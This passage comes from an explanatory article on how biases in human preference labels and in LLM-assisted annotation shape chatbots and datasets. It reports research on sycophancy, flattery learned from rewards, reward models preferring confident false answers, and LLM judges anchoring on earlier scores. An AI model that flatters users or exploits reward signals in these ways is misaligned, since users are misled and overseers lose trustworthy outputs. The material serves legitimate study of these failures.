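so it learns to give 0.41 points for length alone. More labels would only measure the 0.41 more precisely. By comparison, if people would pick a slightly better answer 55% of the time when both had the same length, its extra quality is worth only 0.20 points. A longer but slightly worse answer would therefore score higher.

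The last stage of training can enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, the chatbot ends up giving answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before this stage and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for changing. If the chatbot was equally likely to write the long and the short answer, the results are as follows:

| Penalty ($\lambda$) | Odds of the long answer | Share of long answers |
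|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

The chatbot copies the annotators' bias towards longer answers when the penalty is 1, and amplifies that bias when the penalty is weaker. Real training does not reach this ideal result exactly, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a collection of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. They had a language model compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used these comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. Each feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by at most about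 six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

In a second experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained why the misconception was wrong and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. These crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconception, and they could not look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show how easily a persuasive false answer can convince readers, which is a different problem from readers liking flattery.

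The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 chatbot had the same weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer above the truthful explanation 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues then used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For these misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward model that always favoured truthful answers.

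Some forms of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 trained against its reward model, but the chatbot was already sycophantic before that stage began, so preference labels may not be the only cause.

#### A newer test

Chatbots should often agree with users, since many users are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) therefore separated valid claims from doubtful ones. They used an AI grader to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user in three datasets. HH-RLHF came from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from users of a public website for comparing chatbots, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries.

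| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and point out that it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. They conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that annotators teach chatbots to flatter. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

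"Weak" may also understate what a reward model could learn. Excluding ties, people in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the length example. Other qualities of those answers probably explain part of this tendency. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general.

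Inappropriate agreement can also have a cause unrelated to labels. In tests of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of such agreement by about seven percentage points.

#### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it made the model too flattering. In a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

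Trials had suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks had not included a specific test for sycophancy. A thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two, but it has the same weakness, because a user can enjoy an answer that is bad for them. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account does not establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

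### Tone, length and order

It is easier to tell whether an answer sounds confident than to check its facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes people miss mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' quality, a second marked errors and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves.

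Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers were often shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone does not prove a bias, but the missed errors are stronger evidence of one.

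In a related test, Hosking and colleagues worked out how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A company that collects only overall scores could therefore train a chatbot that rarely refuses but is often wrong.

#### Long answers, lists and jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four reward models then scored both versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

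The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, so the reward models came closest to human judgement on this feature. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

All four reward models were trained on the same collection of labels, so the researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Although that preference for jargon is slight, the reward models strongly favoured jargon in the rewritten answers. In ordinary text, jargon often accompanies real expertise, and a reward model trained only on which answer won can't easily separate the two. Across all five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices between the rewritten answers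 and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Some of a reward model's bias therefore comes from exaggerating patterns in its labels, and annotators can't prevent that by being more careful.

#### The answer people see last

In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people read or listened to pairs of chatbot answers, one answer after the other, and rated each from 1 to 100. They rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first. Longer answers also got higher ratings, and this effect was stronger among people who read than among those who listened.

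The order effect is small, and a team can balance it as it would a preference for the left-hand side, by showing each answer second in half of the comparisons. The effect of length is harder to balance because a team cannot randomise length without changing the answers.

### Familiar wording and sameness

Chatbots tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests, such as repeating the same few jokes. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues proposed that preference labels are partly responsible, because people favour familiar text. They named this tendency typicality bias (summarised in Nik Khah and Bahreini, *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, 2026).

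A small bias of this kind can greatly narrow a chatbot's output. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality $q(y)$ plus a bonus for familiarity, measured by how likely the model was to write the answer before preference training:

$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

Substituting this into the earlier formula for the trained chatbot gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\lambda}\; e^{q(y)/\lambda}$$

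If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, and training just raises each original probability to a power greater than 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the power is 3. Four equally good jokes would change like this:

| Joke | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 64% |
| B | 30% | 27% |
| C | 20% | 8% |
| D | 10% | 1% |

In this example, an annotator would choose joke A over joke C only 53% of the time. The chatbot used to tell A twice as often as C, and now tells it eight times as often.

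The derivation shows that typicality bias could cause the sameness, but not that it is the main cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small models through training and measured how predictable each family's short stories were to a model from the other family. Almost all of the change came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they trained on preferences. At that stage, one family's stories became 9% less surprising and the other's 25%. Preference training then slightly reversed the change. However, predictability is not quite the same as sameness, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that found most of the loss of variety during preference training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) also lists "sharpening", in which training concentrates a model on answers that were already likely, as a rival explanation.

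Verbalized sampling, the remedy Zhang and colleagues named their paper after, requires no retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. This can recover some variety from a trained chatbot, but it does not change the labels or the reward model.

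### Whether people had a preference to record

The biases described so far distort preferences that annotators have, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotators have no preference. They draw on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many people had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

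Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from two other problems. People may construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate may appeal to them more than one with a 10% death rate. People may also interpret the same question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can choose consistently, but their choices measure different things.

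The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets where people scored chatbot answers or prompts on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the same person's ratings of near-identical material differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording.

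Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which an annotator had given clearly different ratings to exactly the same answer, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions apply to the inconsistent ratings, not to preference data as a whole. The classification involves some guesswork. The annotator who gave the reactor request a 0, for example, may have had a firm view about sabotage but not understood the wording.

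#### The effect on harm verdicts

Inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency skews ratings in one direction, so averaging will not remove it. But strict annotators may look more consistent because they rate almost everything near 100, which leaves little room to vary, even if they thought no harder than the rest. Some close verdicts would also flip if a team removed the same number of annotators at random. The 18.6% shows that harm verdicts can depend heavily on which annotators a team keeps, but not which verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it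 is still unknown whether filtering would produce better reward models.

Broukhim and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the idea that people construct preferences as they go. Readers and listeners judged the same words, but the two groups favoured the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. But many of the paired answers may have been close in quality, and noise alone would then produce many disagreements. A single reader's rating had a reliability of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, while the average of about nine readers' ratings reached 0.74.

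### Why flawed choices can still produce useful models

Companies have used RLHF to make chatbots that people find much more helpful, which should not have worked if preference labels were mostly meaningless. RLHF most likely works despite random choices because they do far less damage than choices consistently biased in one direction.

Suppose 60% of choices are careful ones that favour the better of two answers 80% of the time. The effect of the other 40% depends on how people make them:

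| How people make the other 40% of choices | Overall share for the better answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| With the same care | 80% | 1.39 |
| At random | 68% | 0.75 |
| Always for the longer answer, which is worse | 48% | −0.08 |

When careless annotators choose between two chatbot answers at random, the reward model's scores for the answers move closer together, but the better answer still scores higher. If those annotators all choose the longer answer and it is the worse one, the reward model scores it above the better answer.

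Many comparisons are also easy. When one answer had been written for a different question, annotators in Hosking and colleagues' study rated it lower more than 97% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that an inconsistent choice can contain information, since someone who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A. They are concerned about value-laden and unfamiliar questions, such as whether a reply about politics is neutral or a request is dangerous.

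Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these cases need different treatment because their causes differ. A team should discard a non-attitude, rewrite an ambiguous question, and keep a real difference in values. Better statistics, such as a separate error rate for each annotator and each item, wouldn't be enough, because a model that treats all three as noise doesn't show which one is present.

Preference labels seem good enough to teach a chatbot to answer the question, write clearly and avoid obvious mistakes. They are much weaker evidence of which of two plausible answers is true, or of what people would want after thinking it over. Chatbot makers can rely less on these labels where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that safety training and personalisation still depend on human judgement.

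### Adjusting for unreliable choices

#### Weighting each choice

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose trusting some choices more than others. They use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra number, $\beta$, for how closely choices follow the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Developers usually set $\beta$ to the same value for every choice. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and calculate

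$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. The second choice then has little influence on the reward model. Because $D$ depends on the answer the person chose, a good choice on a question that fools most people still counts in full.

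The researchers tested this on thousands of questions designed to provoke 29 biases, including anchoring, and made the biased answer win three quarters of the comparisons. A small language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before training, about 2% after training with a fixed $\beta$, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted $\beta$.

These impressive figures come from biased choices that the researchers simulated, not choices made by people. Every question had a least biased answer that the researchers could treat as correct. Three quarters of the labels favoured the wrong answer, so the information about which answer was right must have come largely from the language model that estimated $D$. The results fit this explanation. Compared with the fixed $\beta$, training improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that this model detected with more than 85%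 accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it could barely detect.

The method also requires someone to decide when people's choices don't reflect what they want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and limit the adjustment to biases that psychologists have studied for a long time. That defence works for errors in judging probability, but it would be much weaker if a company used the method to discount people's liking for warm or informal answers.

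#### Allowing for hidden differences

Weighting choices does not help when annotators want different things. If half of them strongly prefer brief answers and half strongly prefer detailed ones, the pooled choices split evenly. The reward model then gives both kinds of answer the same score, as it would if nobody cared about length.

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Comparisons with other answers can reveal the range. An answer that everyone finds mediocre beats bad answers and loses to good ones, while an answer that divides people wins about half the time against both. A wide range shows developers that people disagree about an answer, which an average score would hide.

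The developer still has to decide what to do about the dispute, just as a site's operator does with jury learning. A wide range can also have more than one cause. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, some of the variation comes from people who had no preference, so a personalised chatbot would be adapting partly to noise.

#### Auditing annotators' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators' choices may change with their state of mind. Someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm may start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If people on the same project work under the same strain, their choices may shift in the same direction.

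Even a modest shift in choices could affect the trained model. Suppose strain affects 20% of choices and raises the chance of picking the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall share of comforting answers chosen would rise from 50% to 53%, giving them a reward advantage of 0.12. With a penalty of 0.1 in the last stage of training, the odds of a comforting answer would be 3.3 times as high.

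The proposed audit looks for choices that drift during a work session, change when the share of distressing prompts rises, or shift at the same time across many annotators. It also compares chatbots' answers to distressed users with their answers to neutral questions, since strain on annotators should mainly affect the answers to distressed users.

Psychological strain may change how people choose between chatbot answers, but this is still a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators and safety labellers, not from people who compare chatbot answers. Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in ratings over 20 comparisons, but their sessions were short and they had removed upsetting material. A proper test needs records of who made each choice, when they made it, and what they had read before it, and outsiders rarely have all of these.

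### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Several teams have tried to remove a particular bias from the reward model directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had extra jargon, vagueness or another unwanted feature. Disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and fell most for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the added pairs made them overcorrect.

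A correction can also move the problem to a feature that nobody was trying to change. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a published reward model and subtracted points for every word or part of a word in an answer. They compared the strongest version of this penalty with training that had no penalty:

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
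|---|---|---|
| Average length, in words or parts of words | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. A likely reason is that dropping qualifications such as "I'm not certain, but" is an easy way to shorten an answer. Reward models tend to score confident answers highly, so dropping these qualifications doesn't lower the chatbot's score.

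Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 chatbot answers to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length might therefore favour sycophancy, although the researchers found no significant increase in it in their own training experiment.

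Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can always distinguish a real improvement from an overcorrection or a shift to another bias, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the collection. The chatbot trained with the reward model writes different answers from those in the collection, and the new bias may appear only in the chatbot's answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

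They recommend using the corrected reward model to train or select answers from at least two different chatbots, then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the resulting answers. This takes more computing than scoring a fixed collection, and a bias that nobody measures can still grow. In the length experiment, a team that checked only length, flattery and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

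## Whether machine labels and suggestions avoid human bias

Because people's labels have so many problems, a team might use a language model instead. The model doesn't get tired or bored, and it can be much cheaper. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the cost of labelling one example at about £0.41 with three crowdworkers, about $0.36 with the expensive commercial model GPT-5.2 Pro, and at most a quarter of a cent with a model on rented or private computers.

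Models also match people well on many clearly defined tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models, trained coders and 165 crowdworkers on labelling tasks from published research. The models agreed more with the coders when the coders agreed more with each other, and the crowdworkers consistently agreed with the coders less than the models did. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini classified research proposals, and its labels agreed with those of two of the researchers, with an average kappa between 0.81 and 0.93.

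Consistency is a weaker argument for using a model to label data. Different annotators' tendencies partly cancel out, but a single model's tendencies affect every item, and having it label the items again mostly produces the same errors.

### When people review a machine's suggestions

Many teams use pre-annotation, in which a machine suggests a label and a person accepts or corrects it. The suggestion can anchor the judgment of the person who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes.

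*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested pre-annotation with 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 passages from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. They could choose any of 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. One group worked unaided. The others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The suggestions appeared as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted answers.

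GPT-4's suggestions saved annotators no time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per passage on average, and those who saw the suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to rate them. But the suggestions changed the labels considerably. Only 40% of the themes GPT-4 suggested had majority support among unaided annotators, compared with 81% to 87% among annotators who saw the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

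Annotators applied one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, to 4 passages without assistance and 19 with it. A health department relying on the assisted labels could have concluded that data mattered far more to people than the unaided labels suggested.

The assisted labels also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Some of the added themes may have been correct, since people can easily overlook one theme among 20 and a suggestion can remind them of it, but there was no answer key to check against. Either way, a team can't fairly test a model on labels that the model has influenced.

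#### Checking figures with correct answers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with an answer key. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI". The researchers wrote these figures themselves so that they could control the mistakes. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong figure.

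| Mistake in the suggested figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure for the wrong year or type of emissions | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the task's rules | 31% |

People were good at spotting mistakes they could find by comparing numbers, but usually missed those that required applying the rules. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the 31% may reflect how hard the rules were as much as trust in the AI.

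About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those who liked AI more missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Their advantage may depend on how many suggestions are wrong. In this test, someone who rejected every figure would have been right 57% of the time, not far below the participants' average of about 67%. If 95% of the suggestions had been correct, extra suspicion could have made participants less accurate.

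The researchers also varied three features of the task:

- **Early errors:** Half of the participants saw three wrong figures at the start and the other half saw three correct ones. This had no lasting effect on their later answers, though ten tables may be too few to build up much trust or distrust.
- **Bonuses:** Offering extra pay to the most accurate 10% did not improve accuracy.
- **Required corrections:** Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others.

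#### Why an earlier study found less harm

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reported more encouraging results. The researchers asked 21 students to label tweets as supporting government measures, opposing them, mentioning them neutrally or not mentioning them. On tweets that experts had already labelled, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for those given suggestions by a fixed model and 83% for those whose model kept learning from their labels. Students also accepted suggestions at a steady rate, which the researchers took as a sign that the students had remained critical.

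But those test tweets came from the model's training data, so 97% of the fixed model's suggestions were correct, and students who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97%. On tweets it had not trained on, the model was only 68% accurate.

Whether suggestions help depends largely on how often they are correct. Suppose a model's yes-or-no suggestions are right with probability $a$. Reviewers catch a share $c$ of the wrong suggestions and mistakenly overturn a share $o$ of the right ones. The accuracy of the final labels is

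$$A = a(1-o) + (1-a)c$$

If reviewers catch 40% of the wrong suggestions and overturn 5% of the right ones, the results are as follows:

| Model's true accuracy | Accuracy of the reviewed labels | Model's apparent accuracy, scored on those labels |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 93% | 94% |
| 68% | 77% | 84% |

An annotator who is right 80% of the time unaided does better with the first model's suggestions and worse with the second's. The weaker model also appears much more accurate than it is, because mistakes the annotator misses count as correct answers.

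Reviewing suggestions can save time on some tasks. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports that total annotation time fell by about 65% when a model tagged stories before a person checked them. The best model's agreement with people was 0.79, compared with 0.87 between people, so reviewers probably still had errors to find, and the time saved doesn't measure how many they found.

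### When a model labels alone

Removing the human reviewer avoids the risk that the model's suggestions will anchor that person's judgment, but it leaves the model's own biases unchecked. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small, freely available models on tweets that people had already labelled. People had labelled 43% of the tweets in the hate-speech test as hateful.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Share of all tweets called hateful |
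|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |

Zephyr labelled exactly the right number of tweets as hateful, but only because its mistakes cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets, which made up 43% of the dataset, and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the other 57%. Each kind of mistake affected about 13.6% of all the tweets. A team that checked only the total number of tweets labelled hateful would have thought the model was accurate.

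On another set of tweets, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive ones and flagged only 3% of the inoffensive ones. Kotte suggests that training models to behave acceptably may make some avoid harmful labels and others overuse them. But the three models differ in several other ways, so the audit could not establish the cause.

All three models also made opinions on abortion look more neutral than they were. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposing abortion, while the models labelled between 28% and 44% that way. Mistral's figure of 44% rose to 54% when the prompt asked for brief reasoning first, and fell to 37% when the prompt emphasised safety and fairness.

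These models are much smaller than today's leading ones, so their error rates may not apply to newer models. The human labels could also be wrong, especially for hate speech. But the models disagreed so much with one another that they could not all have been accurate.

#### Sensitivity to instructions

In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments. The models chose from six labels, including "violence", "propaganda" and "not hateful". For comments about gender, they tried four sets of instructions, from a single line to a detailed prompt with examples. The results from OpenAI's o1 were fairly stable, while those from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral changed much more with the instructions.

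Hasan and colleagues also told the models to label as a person with a particular identity. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels differed 31% of the time depending on whether the prompt said the annotator was a journalist or was not one. The researchers count such differences as bias, but the differences could also show that the model was following its instructions, since it was told to answer as a particular kind of person.

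None of the models met the researchers' demanding standard for a "human-like" annotator, which included a kappa of at least 0.85 with the human labels. Wulczyn and colleagues' crowdworkers reached far less agreement than that on personal attacks. The more detailed prompts gave the models more information, so some of the changes in their labels may have been improvements. The models date from about 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may be more stable.

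#### Models that judge other models

Developers also use language models as judges to score other models' answers. Including an earlier score in the prompt can change the score a judge gives. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some trials, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random number below 4 as its earlier score. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in these trials. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 points for GPT-4.1.

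It is less clear that this was anchoring. If it was, an earlier score of 1 should lower the new score more than one of 3.9. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern in a summarisation task but not in a creative-writing task, where the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. A hint that the text had already failed may have been enough to lower the score. The study did not test high earlier scores, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

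The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older model had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these mistakes when it judged the messages without seeing the earlier label, but only 11% when the prompt included the wrong label. The researchers gave the other messages a false earlier label, and GPT-4.1 switched to it in 10% of the cases it had previously judged correctly. A team that asks one model to check another's labels could therefore preserve many of the original mistakes.

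A warning to ignore earlier verdicts prevented the average loss of accuracy in the test with false labels, but not the lower scores in the summarisation task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help in either case. The safest approach is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

Other irrelevant details can affect a model's labels. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), ratings of a business idea were about 13 points higher when the prompt named Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer than when it named an unknown person. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that source labels on two summaries strongly influenced which one models preferred, even when the same model had written both.

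### Safeguards for assisted labelling

#### Showing suggestions after people decide

The most direct way to protect against anchoring is to record the annotator's label before showing them the machine's. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo did this when labelling what short sentences imply about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. One trained annotator per language judged the sentences independently. A senior expert then reviewed a random sample and some of the cases where the annotator and a model disagreed. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

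The random sample matters because checking only disagreements misses mistakes that the person and the model share. The annotators were also not completely independent of AI, since experts had used GPT-4o to help refine the guidelines.

Showing an annotator each suggestion right after they answer may still affect their later labels, as it did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. A team could avoid this by collecting all of the annotator's own labels before showing any suggestions.

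#### Keeping an unassisted sample

A control sample is a random set of items that people label without suggestions. A team can use it to measure how much the suggestions change the labels and to test the model more fairly. Schroeder and colleagues needed an unaided group to find that one theme became almost five times as common when people saw suggestions. Ideally, the people who label the control sample should not have seen suggestions for other items, because people who have seen them may have learned to answer as the model does.

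Kotte recommends checking a model on 50 to 100 carefully labelled examples before using it on a whole dataset. This is enough to find very large problems, such as a model that misses 73% of offensive tweets, but not enough for precise estimates. If the sample contains 50 hateful tweets and the model misses 32% of them, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

A team can also use the control sample to decide which labels to automate. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, uses machine labels only for categories where they agree well enough with people's labels, and people still label the rest.

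If annotators avoid rejecting suggestions because corrections take extra work, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group decide whether each suggestion is right and another group correct the wrong ones. They have not tested whether this produces better labels.

#### Sorting the machine's errors

An overall accuracy score does not show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Counting misses and false alarms separately, as Kotte did, reveals errors that cancel out in the total. For rating scales, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose another method in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*. They call an answer one step from the correct rating a boundary error, and an answer two or more steps away a conceptual error.

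They also try to separate errors due to an ambiguous task from those specific to the model. Two people who did not help set the correct answers label a small sample. If people make a certain type of error on a share $h$ of the items and the model makes it on a share $m$, the researchers estimate the task's contribution as

$$T = \frac{h}{h+m}\,m$$

They attribute the remaining errors, $m - T$, to the model. For example, if people make boundary errors on 20% of items and the model makes them on 30%, they would attribute 12 of the model's 30 percentage points to the task and 18 to the model.

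Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 made fewer model-specific errors than GPT-3.5 on four education tasks, while the errors attributed to the task hardly changed. They conclude that better models can do little about ambiguity in the task. But their formula makes such a small change likely. In one example, when the model's error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the share attributed to the task falls only from 12% to 10%. The formula also does not account for whether people and the model make mistakes on the same items.

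Distinguishing boundary errors from conceptual errors is more useful. Frequent boundary errors suggest that the guidelines need more examples of close cases, and frequent conceptual errors that the definition needs revising.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

Most of these studies treat human labels as the correct answers, so they cannot show whether a model is less biased than people. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, argues that teams should check machine labels against human judgements but allow for bias in those judgements. Comparing agreement among people with agreement between people and models avoids treating either set of labels as correct, but it cannot detect a bias that people and models share.

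A better study would use items with reliable answers from another source, such as medical images with biopsy results. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to three groups and compare their labels with those from a model working alone:

| Method | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| People alone | How often people err, and in which direction |
| Model alone | Whether its errors are smaller or lean another way |
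| People who see suggestions first | Whether reviewers correct the model's errors or adopt them |
| People who decide before seeing suggestions | Whether recording their own answers first protects their judgement |

Everyone would work from the same guidelines, and the researchers would test several current models and prompt wordings. They would count missed cases and false alarms separately for each group of patients. They could also train the same image-recognition model on each set of labels and test it against the biopsy results to see which labelling errors affect the finished system.

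No test can establish whether a comment is offensive in the way a biopsy can establish whether a tumour is cancerous. For a website's moderation system, researchers could instead collect opinions from a large, representative sample of its users, without showing them any machine suggestions. They could then test whether a language model or a small team of annotators better predicts the range of opinions within each group of users. The site would still have to decide whether those opinions should determine its rules.
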